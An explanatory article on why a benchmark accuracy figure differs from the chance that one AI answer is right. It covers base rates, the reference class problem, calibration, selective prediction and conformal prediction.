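# Benchmark accuracy and the reliability of a single AI answer

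## What a benchmark accuracy figure measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, and they usually report the result as a percentage. A system with 90% accuracy answered 90 of every 100 test questions correctly. This percentage describes performance over the whole set, but someone who uses the system at work wants to know whether a particular answer is right. The percentage equals the chance that the answer is right only under some conditions, which seldom hold outside the test. People make several different mistakes when they assume that these conditions hold.

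*Aggregate accuracy* is the share of a benchmark's questions that a system answers correctly. *Per-answer reliability* is the chance that a particular answer is correct, given the available information about the question and the answer.

### From single marks to one percentage

Many current benchmarks test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. An evaluator sends the model each question, collects the answer and marks it right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, a short program can compare the model's choice with an answer key. Open-ended answers are harder to mark, so evaluators often use a second language model to mark them with a marking guide. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check such automatic marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

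The evaluator then counts the right answers and divides by the number of questions. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, its aggregate accuracy is 90%. The list of 1,000 marks shows which 100 questions the model got wrong and whether they had anything in common, but the percentage leaves this out. Readers often can't see the list. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one statistical model to many benchmarks, uses average scores because question-by-question results are unavailable for many of them. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* that each question normally gets a single mark from a single wording, so even the full list doesn't show whether the model would have answered the same question correctly in other words.

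The 90% can also refer to two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A model that answers 900 of the 1,000 test questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 90% on that run. The same 90% is only an estimate of its generalized accuracy, with the usual 95% margin running from about 88% to 92%. Published scores often omit this margin. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that their creators rarely performed statistical tests.

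### Who reads the percentage

A *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system, as distinct from the one that built it. A hospital that buys a tool for reading X-rays is a deployer. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal purposes. It defines a "provider" as a person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and brings it to market under its own name.

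Deployers get accuracy figures from official paperwork as well as sales material. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, tells US federal agencies to request a model, system or data card from anyone selling them a language model. These cards are summaries written by the developer, and they often contain benchmark scores. The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must give deployers the expected level of accuracy, the metrics behind it, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for one list of high-risk systems and on 2 August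 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Hospitals often use AI tools built by other organizations, so the accuracy figures they rely on may have been measured elsewhere. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, and that 88% of those had tools from third-party developers. Hospitals can also test the tools themselves. Using the previous year's survey, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 65.6% of hospitals with predictive models had checked most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data. The other 34.4% had checked some, few or none. Approval records don't always supply the missing information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial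 Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a reported sample size for only 46.7% of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 1995 and 2023. The median sample was 300, and an accuracy of 90% measured on 300 cases is uncertain by about 3.4 percentage points either way.

Some people who use benchmarks are already cautious about the scores. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy, all in the United States. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute measure. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. One interviewee in product development reported getting "very nervous" when colleagues called a model ready for launch because of a benchmark. Most of the 19 had technical jobs, but evaluation results also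 reach people in other roles. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments, NIST gave business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as examples of people who use evaluation reports.

### When 90% is the right figure for answer number 1,001

The model with 900 right answers out of 1,000 now gets a new question. What is the chance that answer number 1,001 is correct?

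The chance that the model answers a new question correctly is 90%, give or take the margin above, if the question comes from the same mix as the test questions and the person asking knows nothing else that bears on whether the answer is right. For example, if the evaluator had written 1,001 questions, shuffled them, and kept one back at random, 90% would be the best available estimate for the spare question before anyone looked at it.

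The first of these conditions is already demanding. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), which compares benchmarks with psychological tests, lists three statistical requirements that researchers know well: the questions should be a representative sample, the test should be independent of the systems taking it, and it should be large enough. The paper adds that researchers often treat a benchmark score as a measure of performance on the task itself, without the supporting argument that psychologists would expect.

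The second condition fails almost as soon as someone reads the question. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 test questions asked the model to look up a fact and 400 asked it to work something out, and it got 594 of the first group and 306 of the second right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. A user with a look-up question should expect a right answer about 99% of the time, and a user whose question needs working out about 76% of the time. The 90% average is the wrong estimate for both users, even though the new questions come from the same mix as the old. The model's answer can also carry information about whether it is right, for example when it contains hedging or contradictions.

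The average is enough for some purposes. A deployer asking a model with 90% accuracy 10,000 questions from the same mix as the benchmark should expect about 1,000 wrong answers, and can estimate the cost of catching them or letting them through. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on who catches the errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but inadequate for working alone. It also notes that standard accuracy counts every failure equally, so an answer in the wrong format counts as much as a deleted database.

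### Four misreadings

Four mistakes account for most of the distance between an accuracy figure and a sound judgement about a single case. Each has a form that could come up in any office:

1. *Every answer has the same chance of being right.* "The model is 90% accurate, so there is a 10% chance that this answer is wrong."
2. *The rate at which a system flags innocent cases is the chance that a flagged case is innocent.* "The detector flags only 1 honest essay in 100, so it is 99% certain that this student cheated."
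3. *A rate from one population holds in another.* "It got 90% on the medical exam, so it will be right about 90% of our patients."
4. *A rate for one attempt holds for every attempt.* "It gets 90% of these questions right, so for those 90% we can count on it whenever they come up."

Like the look-up and working-out questions above, comparisons between models show the problem with assuming that every question has an equal chance of being answered correctly. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models with more than 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. They found that any two of these models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Two models can each answer 70% of questions correctly without getting the same questions right. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally likely to answer a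 deployer's particular question correctly.

The sentence about the student confuses two rates. The *false-positive rate* is the share of negative cases that a system wrongly flags, here 1 honest essay in 100. The *predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that the system flags correctly, which is what a teacher with a flagged essay needs to know. Calculating the predictive value from the false-positive rate also requires the share of real cases that the system catches and the *base rate*, which is the share of all examined cases that are real. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 students cheated and the detector catches all 20. It also flags about 10 of the 980 honest students. About one in three of the flagged students is therefore innocent, while the teacher believed it was one in a hundred.

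The same problem arises in medical screening. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites studies of tools that catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays when tuned to miss as few as possible. At that setting, they correctly clear only 28% to 67% of normal X-rays. In a clinic where four X-rays in five are normal, most of the flagged ones would be normal too, so the 99% figure would be a very poor guide to whether a particular flagged X-ray is abnormal.

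The easiest mistake is probably to apply a rate measured on one population to another, since a deployer's own cases are almost never the ones in the test. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive performance in healthcare AI to differences between the population evaluated and the population in use. The format of the test can also differ from actual use. One researcher whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed had found that scores on multiple-choice medical questions did not carry over well to clinical settings. Predictive value is especially sensitive to a change in population because it varies with the base rate, even when the detector behaves exactly as before. At a school where 5 students in 1,000 cheat, the same essay detector flags those 5 and about 10 honest students, so about two-thirds of the students it flags are innocent.

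Two imaginary models illustrate the mistake about repeated attempts. On a test of 1,000 questions, model A gets the same 900 right and the same 100 wrong every time. Model B has a 90% chance of getting each question right, so its errors fall on different questions in each run. Both score about 90%. A deployer who finds the 100 questions model A gets wrong can keep the model away from them and trust it on the rest. Model B has no fixed set of bad questions to find, and it would get only about 590 of the 1,000 right five times in a row. The Princeton University researchers make the same distinction for real agents, noting that a targeted remedy is possible when failures occur on a fixed set of tasks but not when they vary from run to run.

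A 90% model cannot both have an equal chance of answering every question correctly and dependably repeat its result on each question. Model B fits the first description and model A the second, and a deployer cannot tell from the score alone which is closer to the model in use. Real systems fall somewhere in between. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, gives a small example from two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, results varied more from question to question but were steadier on any one question, which is closer to model A. The reverse was true of problems about whether an argument is logically valid. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) observes that two agents with identical average accuracy can differ substantially in consistency, though in its own small sample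 the more accurate agents were also more consistent.

### When the average itself is wrong

All four misreadings can happen even when the average is correct. Faulty answer keys and leaked test questions make the average itself wrong. If the key is wrong on 30 of the 1,000 questions, and the model answered all 30 correctly but was marked wrong, its real score is 93% rather than 90%. If 200 of the questions were in the model's training material and it got all of those right, it got only 700 of the other 800 right, so 87.5% is a better estimate of its accuracy on new questions.

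Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also hide a model's own failures. Once a model's score approaches the maximum, researchers tend to blame the benchmark for the remaining errors and move on to a harder one. In *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up questions from ten existing benchmarks so that a reliable model should score 100%. They found that the leading models of the time still failed on some simple tasks, and noise in the original keys had hidden those failures.

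Whoever builds and runs the test can address these problems by checking the answer keys by hand and keeping the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

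## Probability theory: from an average to a single answer

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Let p(x) be the chance that a model answers question x correctly. If the model always gets the question right, p(x) is 1, and if it never does, p(x) is 0. Aggregate accuracy is the average of p(x) over the n questions in the test:

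accuracy = [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)] ÷ n

A single run's score only estimates this average, because the answer to a question with p(x) = 0.5 is still either right or wrong in that run.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) base their analysis of AI agents on the same quantity. They point out that p(x) depends on the model as well as the question, since another model may answer the same question correctly more often. In their example, an agent faces two tasks, one of which comes up three times as often as the other. It succeeds on the common task 20% of the time and on the rare one 80% of the time, so its average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%, which is not close to its rate on either task.

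### Three models with the same average

Models A and B from the previous section both average 90%. A always gets the same 90% of questions right, while B has a 0.9 chance of getting each question right. A third imaginary model, C, is always right on 80% of questions and has a 0.5 chance of being right on each of the other 20%, so its average is also 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

*All-k success* is the chance that a model answers the same question correctly in all k attempts, each made in a new conversation. For a particular question x, it is p(x)ᵏ. For a question picked at random, it is the average of p(x)ᵏ across questions. With five attempts, model A scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, model B scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and model C scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.81.

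| Model | Chance of success on each question | Five attempts at one question all right | Twenty different questions all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 90% of questions, 0 on 10% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.9 on every question | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| C | 1 on 80% of questions, 0.5 on 20% | 0.81 | 0.12 |

The last column is the same for all three models because each of the twenty questions is drawn separately at random. Each model has a 90% chance of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, and its results on different questions are independent, so the chance of twenty right answers is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. With repeated attempts, all five are at the same randomly drawn question. If model A gets the first attempt right, it is certain to get the other four right, whereas model B could still get any of them wrong.

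Among models with a 90% average, model B has the lowest possible success on repeated attempts and model A the highest, so all-5 success lies between 0.59 and 0.90 if the attempts are independent. All-2 success equals the square of the average plus the variance of p(x), the usual measure of spread. It is 0.90 for model A, 0.81 for model B and 0.85 for model C. Subtracting the square of the average, 0.81, gives variances of 0.09, 0 and 0.04. An evaluator who runs the same test twice can therefore estimate how much a model's chance of success varies between questions.

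The 0.12 chance of twenty right answers also assumes that the questions are independent, and at work they often aren't. Suppose a lawyer asks model A twenty questions about one contract, and the model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on the kind of contract. The chance of twenty right answers is then 0.90. Over many contracts, the lawyer gets the same number of wrong answers on average as with independent questions, but they come in batches of twenty.

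### A different mix of questions

Average accuracy also depends on the proportion of each kind of question. Suppose a company finds that a model correctly answers 95% of customers' routine questions and 45% of their hard ones. If a tenth of the questions are hard, accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The company then publishes answers to the routine questions on its website, so fewer customers ask them. Half of the remaining questions are hard, and accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%.

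The model's accuracy on each kind of question has not changed. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of hard questions lowers the average by five points, and if the model receives only hard questions, its accuracy is 45%. A deployer could have calculated this in advance from the two separate rates, but not from the 90% figure alone.

Predictive value changes with the mix of cases in the same way, as the essay detector showed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives it in one line, where the detection rate is the share of real cases that the system flags:

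predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

No supplier can state a predictive value for a deployer without knowing or assuming the deployer's base rate.

### What a confidence interval covers

A score of 900 out of 1,000 has a 95% confidence interval of about 88.1% to 91.9%. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew 1,000 questions from the same large pool and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true average over the pool.

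The interval from 88.1% to 91.9% is for the average score. As a range for the chance that each answer is right, it would be roughly correct for model B but badly wrong for model A, which has no question with a chance anywhere near 90%. Milletarì and Kundu separate the uncertainty in an average score into a part that comes from which questions happened to be in the test and a part that comes from how the model happened to answer them. All three models have a total variance of 0.09 per question. For model A, all of it is of the first kind, and for model B, all of it is of the second. Model C has 0.04 of the first and 0.05 of the second. With one attempt per question, the interval depends only on the total, so it is the same for all three.

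Asking each of the 1,000 questions five times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. The margin of error stays at 1.9 percentage points for model A but shrinks to about 1.4 points for model C and 0.8 for model B. Adding questions reduces the margin for all three models. A test of 100,000 questions would narrow the interval to between 89.8% and 90.2%, but it would not change the differences between questions, and model A would still be certain to fail on a tenth of them.

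The interval doesn't account for a change in the mix of questions either. The company whose accuracy fell to 70% could have begun with a correctly calculated interval of 88.1% to 91.9%. Milletarì and Kundu note that extra attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

There is some evidence that people confuse the precision of an average with the variation between cases. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* found in experiments that showing people the uncertainty of an average led them to underestimate how much individual outcomes vary.

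### Does a single answer have a probability?

An answer on a screen is already right or wrong, even if nobody has checked it, so the meaning of "a 90% chance of being right" is not obvious. One interpretation is that 90% of the answers in a group of similar answers are right, and the user applies that rate to this one. But a single answer belongs to many groups, and their rates can differ.

Suppose a nurse asks a model, in Portuguese, about the dose of a drug for a child. In testing, the model might have been right on 92% of medical questions, 84% of questions in Portuguese and 75% of questions that involve a calculation. The nurse's question belongs to all three groups, and the test may have included only two or three questions like it in every respect, so it is unclear which rate the nurse should use.

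Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the group whose rate someone applies to a single case. The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any individual has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His advice is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with the questions in Portuguese and the questions that involve a calculation.

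Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it whenever they offer real guidance. In Hájek's view, every probability is conditional on something, so an event has no unconditional probability. That removes the puzzle about which rate is the true one, but someone who has to act still needs to choose what to condition on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that the difficulty with individual cases lies in the reference class and that reinterpreting probabilities as beliefs doesn't solve it.

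In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) considers a student named Karl who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl's chance of failing could be the rate at which he fails his other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. If Karl can retake the statistics exam as often as he likes, his failure rate over many attempts gives a third figure, which data about other students or other exams wouldn't change. For a language model, the first figure corresponds to its error rate on a whole benchmark, the second to other models' error rate on the same question, and the third to 1 − p(x).

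Dawid questions whether Karl's long-run failure rate is a good measure of his risk on the first attempt. If each failure damages Karl's confidence and each pass raises it, that rate depends partly on how his first few attempts happen to go. The same doubt applies to p(x) as the real probability that a language model's answer is right, but less strongly. A model that starts each attempt in a new conversation has no memory of earlier attempts, so its p(x) is steadier than Karl's. In a long conversation, the doubt applies again because the model's earlier answers are part of its input.

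A bigger difficulty is that p(x) is the chance of a correct answer, judged before the model has answered. A user who then spots a contradiction in the answer has good reason to lower that estimate. The user wants the chance given everything they can find out about the question and the answer, and two users who have found out different things can reasonably arrive at different figures.

### The dispute over violence risk

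Psychologists, psychiatrists and statisticians have argued for years about applying a group's rate of violent crime to one individual. Courts and clinicians use scoring tools such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35%) committed another violent act after their release. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that such figures are "virtually meaningless" for an individual. They calculated that the margin of error around the 35% was 27% to 44% for the group, but 3% to 91% for a single member of it.

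The second margin comes from entering a sample size of 1 instead of 116 into a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. The same step would turn a benchmark score of 90% into a range from 17% to nearly 100% for one answer. The range would be the same whether the test had 300 questions or 3 million, which suggests an error in the method.

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that the formula is meaningless with a sample size of 1 when the rate comes from a larger sample. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean to someone who knows only which category a person is in. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, went through the mathematics in more detail. An observed rate of 13% in a sample of one would require 0.13 of a person to reoffend. The formula also fails when the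 sample really is one person. If the true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time. Changing the sample size affects how precise the formula's estimate is, but it is still an estimate of the group's rate.

Karl Hanson and Philip Howard made a different objection in 2010. A person either reoffends or doesn't, so a range meant to contain 95% of the possible outcomes for one person has to run from 0 to 1 whenever the chance of reoffending is between 5% and 95%. They imagined a test that sorts offenders without error into a group with a 94% chance of reoffending and a group with a 6% chance. Such a test would transform the work of prisons and courts, yet the range for each person would still run from 0 to 1. The width of the range therefore doesn't measure how good a prediction is. An AI answer with a 90% chance of being right also has a range of 0 to 1.

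The critics also showed why a group's rate can guide a decision about one case. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, replaces offenders with pennies, using the real figures for nine categories of offender as the counts for nine jars. Two sisters, Mary and Kathy, inherit the jars and bet on whether the next coin from a given jar comes from the Denver mint. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, 19 of them Denver pennies, Mary is indifferent between buying and selling a 17-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the next coin is a Denver penny. She can't predict that coin, but she would be foolish to pay 60 cents for the ticket. Kathy has also heard that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from year to year, so she includes the results from the other jars, arrives at a higher estimate, and would gladly buy at 17 cents.

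Hart, Michie and Cooke were therefore wrong about the statistics. Their margins for individuals have no valid interpretation, and even a wide margin wouldn't have made the group's rate useless for decisions. Their stronger point, which doesn't depend on the formula, was that members of a group can differ in ways the group's rate doesn't reveal. In a letter titled *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?*, Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2008) defended the scoring tools by citing more than 40 evaluations of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and a related tool, covering about 8,000 people. Hart, Michie and Cooke replied by quoting Grove and Meehl, two well-known advocates of statistical prediction, who called the choice of reference class "a real problem, not a fallacious objection". Good average performance over 8,000 people doesn't settle which group a particular person belongs in.

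Imrey and Dawid accept that individuals may differ, and show why the size of the differences can't be determined from the usual data. In one population, everyone has a 60% chance of reoffending. In another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the other 40% never will. If two people are picked at random from either population and each is observed once, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Larger samples don't help, because the two populations produce the same pattern of results at every sample size. Telling them apart would require observing the same people repeatedly, which Imrey and Dawid remark is neither possible nor desirable for violent crime.

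### What follows for an AI answer

The critics' argument also applies to AI, with the same limit. Mary is right to price her ticket at 17 cents as long as the coin comes from that jar and she knows nothing more about it. These match the previous section's two conditions for using 90% as the probability that a new answer is correct, and a deployer seldom meets either.

Unlike a prisoner's release, a question to an AI system can be repeated many times. Repeating benchmark questions would quickly distinguish model A from model B. But an evaluator can only measure p(x) on questions with an answer key. On a new question, repeated attempts show how consistent the model's answers are, and model A might give the same wrong answer every time.

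Dawid judges probabilities for single cases by comparing a forecaster's stated probabilities with what happens, without assuming that each case has a true probability. In a place where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is right on average. But on the odd-numbered days alone, it rains either every time or never. Dawid's full test requires the stated probabilities to match the outcomes in every subset of cases that someone could pick out using the available information. A deployer who labels every answer "90% likely to be right" has the same problem as the forecaster, because the figure is correct across all the answers but too high for the hard questions.

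Dawid shows that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass the full test, their probabilities must converge as the cases accumulate. This is about as close as probability theory gets to an objective figure for a single case, but the figure depends on the information used, and no method can guarantee a pass. Changing the forecasts for a handful of cases also doesn't affect the result, so the test never fixes the probability of any one of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when a system makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

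The practical course for a deployer is to use a reference class that is narrower than the whole benchmark but still large enough to measure a rate. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test questions were hard and the model got 45 of them right. That 45% is a much better guide to a hard question than the overall 90%, but its margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way. If only 20 of the hard questions concerned the deployer's own field and the model got 9 of those right, the rate would still be 45%, but the margin would be about 22 points. Dawid describes the same trade-off, in which more detailed information allows sharper forecasts but makes them harder to get right. Sorting questions by topic and difficulty quickly leaves few in each group. A deployer can also narrow the class by grouping answers by the model's own confidence score, which requires no list of topics and can reflect the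 answer as well as the question.

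## Selective prediction: sorting answers by confidence

If an AI system indicates which of its answers are doubtful, users can judge a single answer by more than the system's average accuracy. In *selective prediction*, the system attaches a confidence score to each answer and gives the answer only if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains or refers the question to a person. The score might be the probability the model assigns to its answer, a percentage it states when asked, or the share of repeated attempts that agree.

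### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and an evaluator sorts its answers from most to least confident. The system got 594 of the top 600 right, 261 of the next 300, and 45 of the last 100. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a confidence threshold lets through only the top 600 answers, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1%.

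| Answers let through | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Selective risk of a system with uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 600 | 60% | 6 | 1% | 10% |
| Top 900 | 90% | 45 | 5% | 10% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% | 10% |

A *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The last column shows a second system, which also gets 900 questions right but whose confidence scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its curve is flat. If the first system abstains on its 400 least confident answers, it avoids 94 errors and gives up 306 right answers. Doing the same, the second system avoids only about 40 errors and gives up about 360 right answers. A deployer can't tell the two systems apart from benchmark accuracy alone, because it is the same for both.

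Selective risk is still an average. The 5% risk at 90% coverage combines a 1% error rate in the top 600 answers with a 13% error rate in the next 300, so an answer that only just passed the threshold is much less reliable than the 5% average. The 1% rate is also uncertain because it is based on six errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 2.2%.

### Choosing a threshold

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule for abstaining long before language models existed. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the cost-based version to Chow's 1970 paper. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $100, referring a question to staff costs $10, and a right answer costs nothing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of $100 × (1 − p), which is less than $10 only when p is above 0.9. In general, the system should answer when

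p > 1 − (cost of referral ÷ cost of error)

By this rule, the system in the example should answer only the top 600 questions. The next 300 answers are right 87% of the time, so each has an expected cost of $13, which is more than a referral. The total cost is $4,600 if the system answers 600 questions, $5,500 if it answers 900 and $10,000 if it answers all of them. The threshold has to be right for the least confident answers it lets through, but the selective risk averages these with more reliable ones. A manager who looked only at the selective risk might have chosen 900, because the average error rate would be 5%, well below 10%.

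Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities and known costs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Costs can be just as hard to determine. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot handing control back to a driver.

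The alternative is to study the trade-off between risk and coverage without setting a penalty for errors or abstentions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how much coverage a system can have if it must never make a mistake. They assumed that one rule in a known set of candidate rules classifies every case correctly. Their system keeps all the candidates that fit its training examples and answers only when they all agree. The correct rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer can't be wrong. If the set of candidates is finite, the share of cases on which the system abstains shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

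With infinitely many candidate rules, the guarantee can become worthless. El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution of cases for which a system that must never err has to abstain on everything, even when the rules only draw a straight boundary between two groups. They conclude that very low risk may in general require very low coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv turned the idea into a method for trained neural networks. The user chooses a target error rate, and the method searches for a confidence threshold that meets it, using a sample of cases with known answers. At each threshold it tries, the method counts the errors among the answers above the threshold and calculates an upper limit on their true error rate that accounts for the sample size. It then tries a stricter threshold if the limit is above the target, or a looser one if the limit is below.

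One test of the method used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a network with 93.5% accuracy. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The method guaranteed at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding each target, but only for new cases from the same distribution as the sample.

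Their results on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, are a real example of two systems with the same accuracy and different curves. They tested one network with each of two confidence scores. At 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% with the score based on the network's strongest output, and more than 20% with the score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network.

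A deployer can also start by choosing the coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes fixing the risk and maximising coverage from fixing the coverage and minimising risk. A hospital whose radiologists have time to review one scan in ten would probably fix the coverage, since its staffing already determines how many scans the system can refer.

### Calibration and ranking

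*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If the system in the example gives 99% confidence to its top 600 answers, 87% to the next 300 and 45% to the last 100, it is perfectly calibrated on the test. A system that gives 90% to all 1,000 answers is also calibrated, because 900 of them are right, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for every answer.

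A system can also rank its answers well while stating the wrong probabilities. Suppose it attaches 99.9%, 99% and 98% to the three groups instead. It is now badly overconfident about the last 100 answers, but their order hasn't changed, so the risk–coverage curve is exactly the same. A deployer with test results can see that answers marked "98%" were right 45% of the time and replace the figure. As Geifman and El-Yaniv note, a score for choosing which cases to reject has to rank them sensibly but doesn't have to be a true probability. Chow's rule does need a true probability, because it compares that probability with the costs.

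A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.87 for the system in the example and 0.5 for the one that always attaches 90%. Calibration error can't replace this measure, and it doesn't show how often a model is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if it is always right.

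### Calibration within groups

A system can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within a particular group, as the previous section's label of "90% likely to be right" was for the hard questions. *Multicalibration* requires the stated probabilities to be approximately correct within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) proved that this is possible for any collection of large groups, using a predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

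Multicalibration reduces the reference class problem but doesn't remove it. The previous section's nurse asked in Portuguese about a child's dose. A multicalibrated model could give probabilities that match how often its answers are correct on medical questions, on questions in Portuguese and on calculations, so the nurse wouldn't have to choose between three conflicting rates. But the probabilities could still be wrong for medical calculations in Portuguese, unless the developer included that combination as a group and had enough examples of it.

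### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a list of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right answer. Suppose a deployer has 999 past cases with known answers. It records the score the model gave the right answer in each case and ranks these scores from highest to lowest. If the 900th score is 0.12, the system lists every possible answer that scores at least 0.12 in each new case.

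If the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the top 900 and appearing on the list. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces long lists.

But the 90% is an average over cases. As with the company's customer questions in the previous section, the rate might be 95% for routine cases and only 45% for hard ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that many users want a guarantee that is "valid for a given individual, not merely on average over a population". They say an exact guarantee of that kind is known to be impossible without assumptions about how the cases are distributed.

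*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) explains that when cases vary continuously, a method that guarantees how often its lists contain the right answer, for each exact case and under every possible distribution, has to produce trivial lists. A list of every possible answer would satisfy the guarantee, for example, but would be useless to the user. Informative lists can't meet this guarantee because no past patient matches a new one exactly in age, weight and blood pressure, so past data can't rule out that patients exactly like this one are an exception.

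Barber and colleagues looked for guarantees stronger than an average over all cases but weaker than a guarantee for each individual case, and the 2025 paper reports that they ran into difficulties there too. A deployer can still get separate guarantees for a few large groups by running the procedure on each group. With 999 routine cases and 999 hard ones, it could promise 90% for both, but the lists for the hard cases would be longer.

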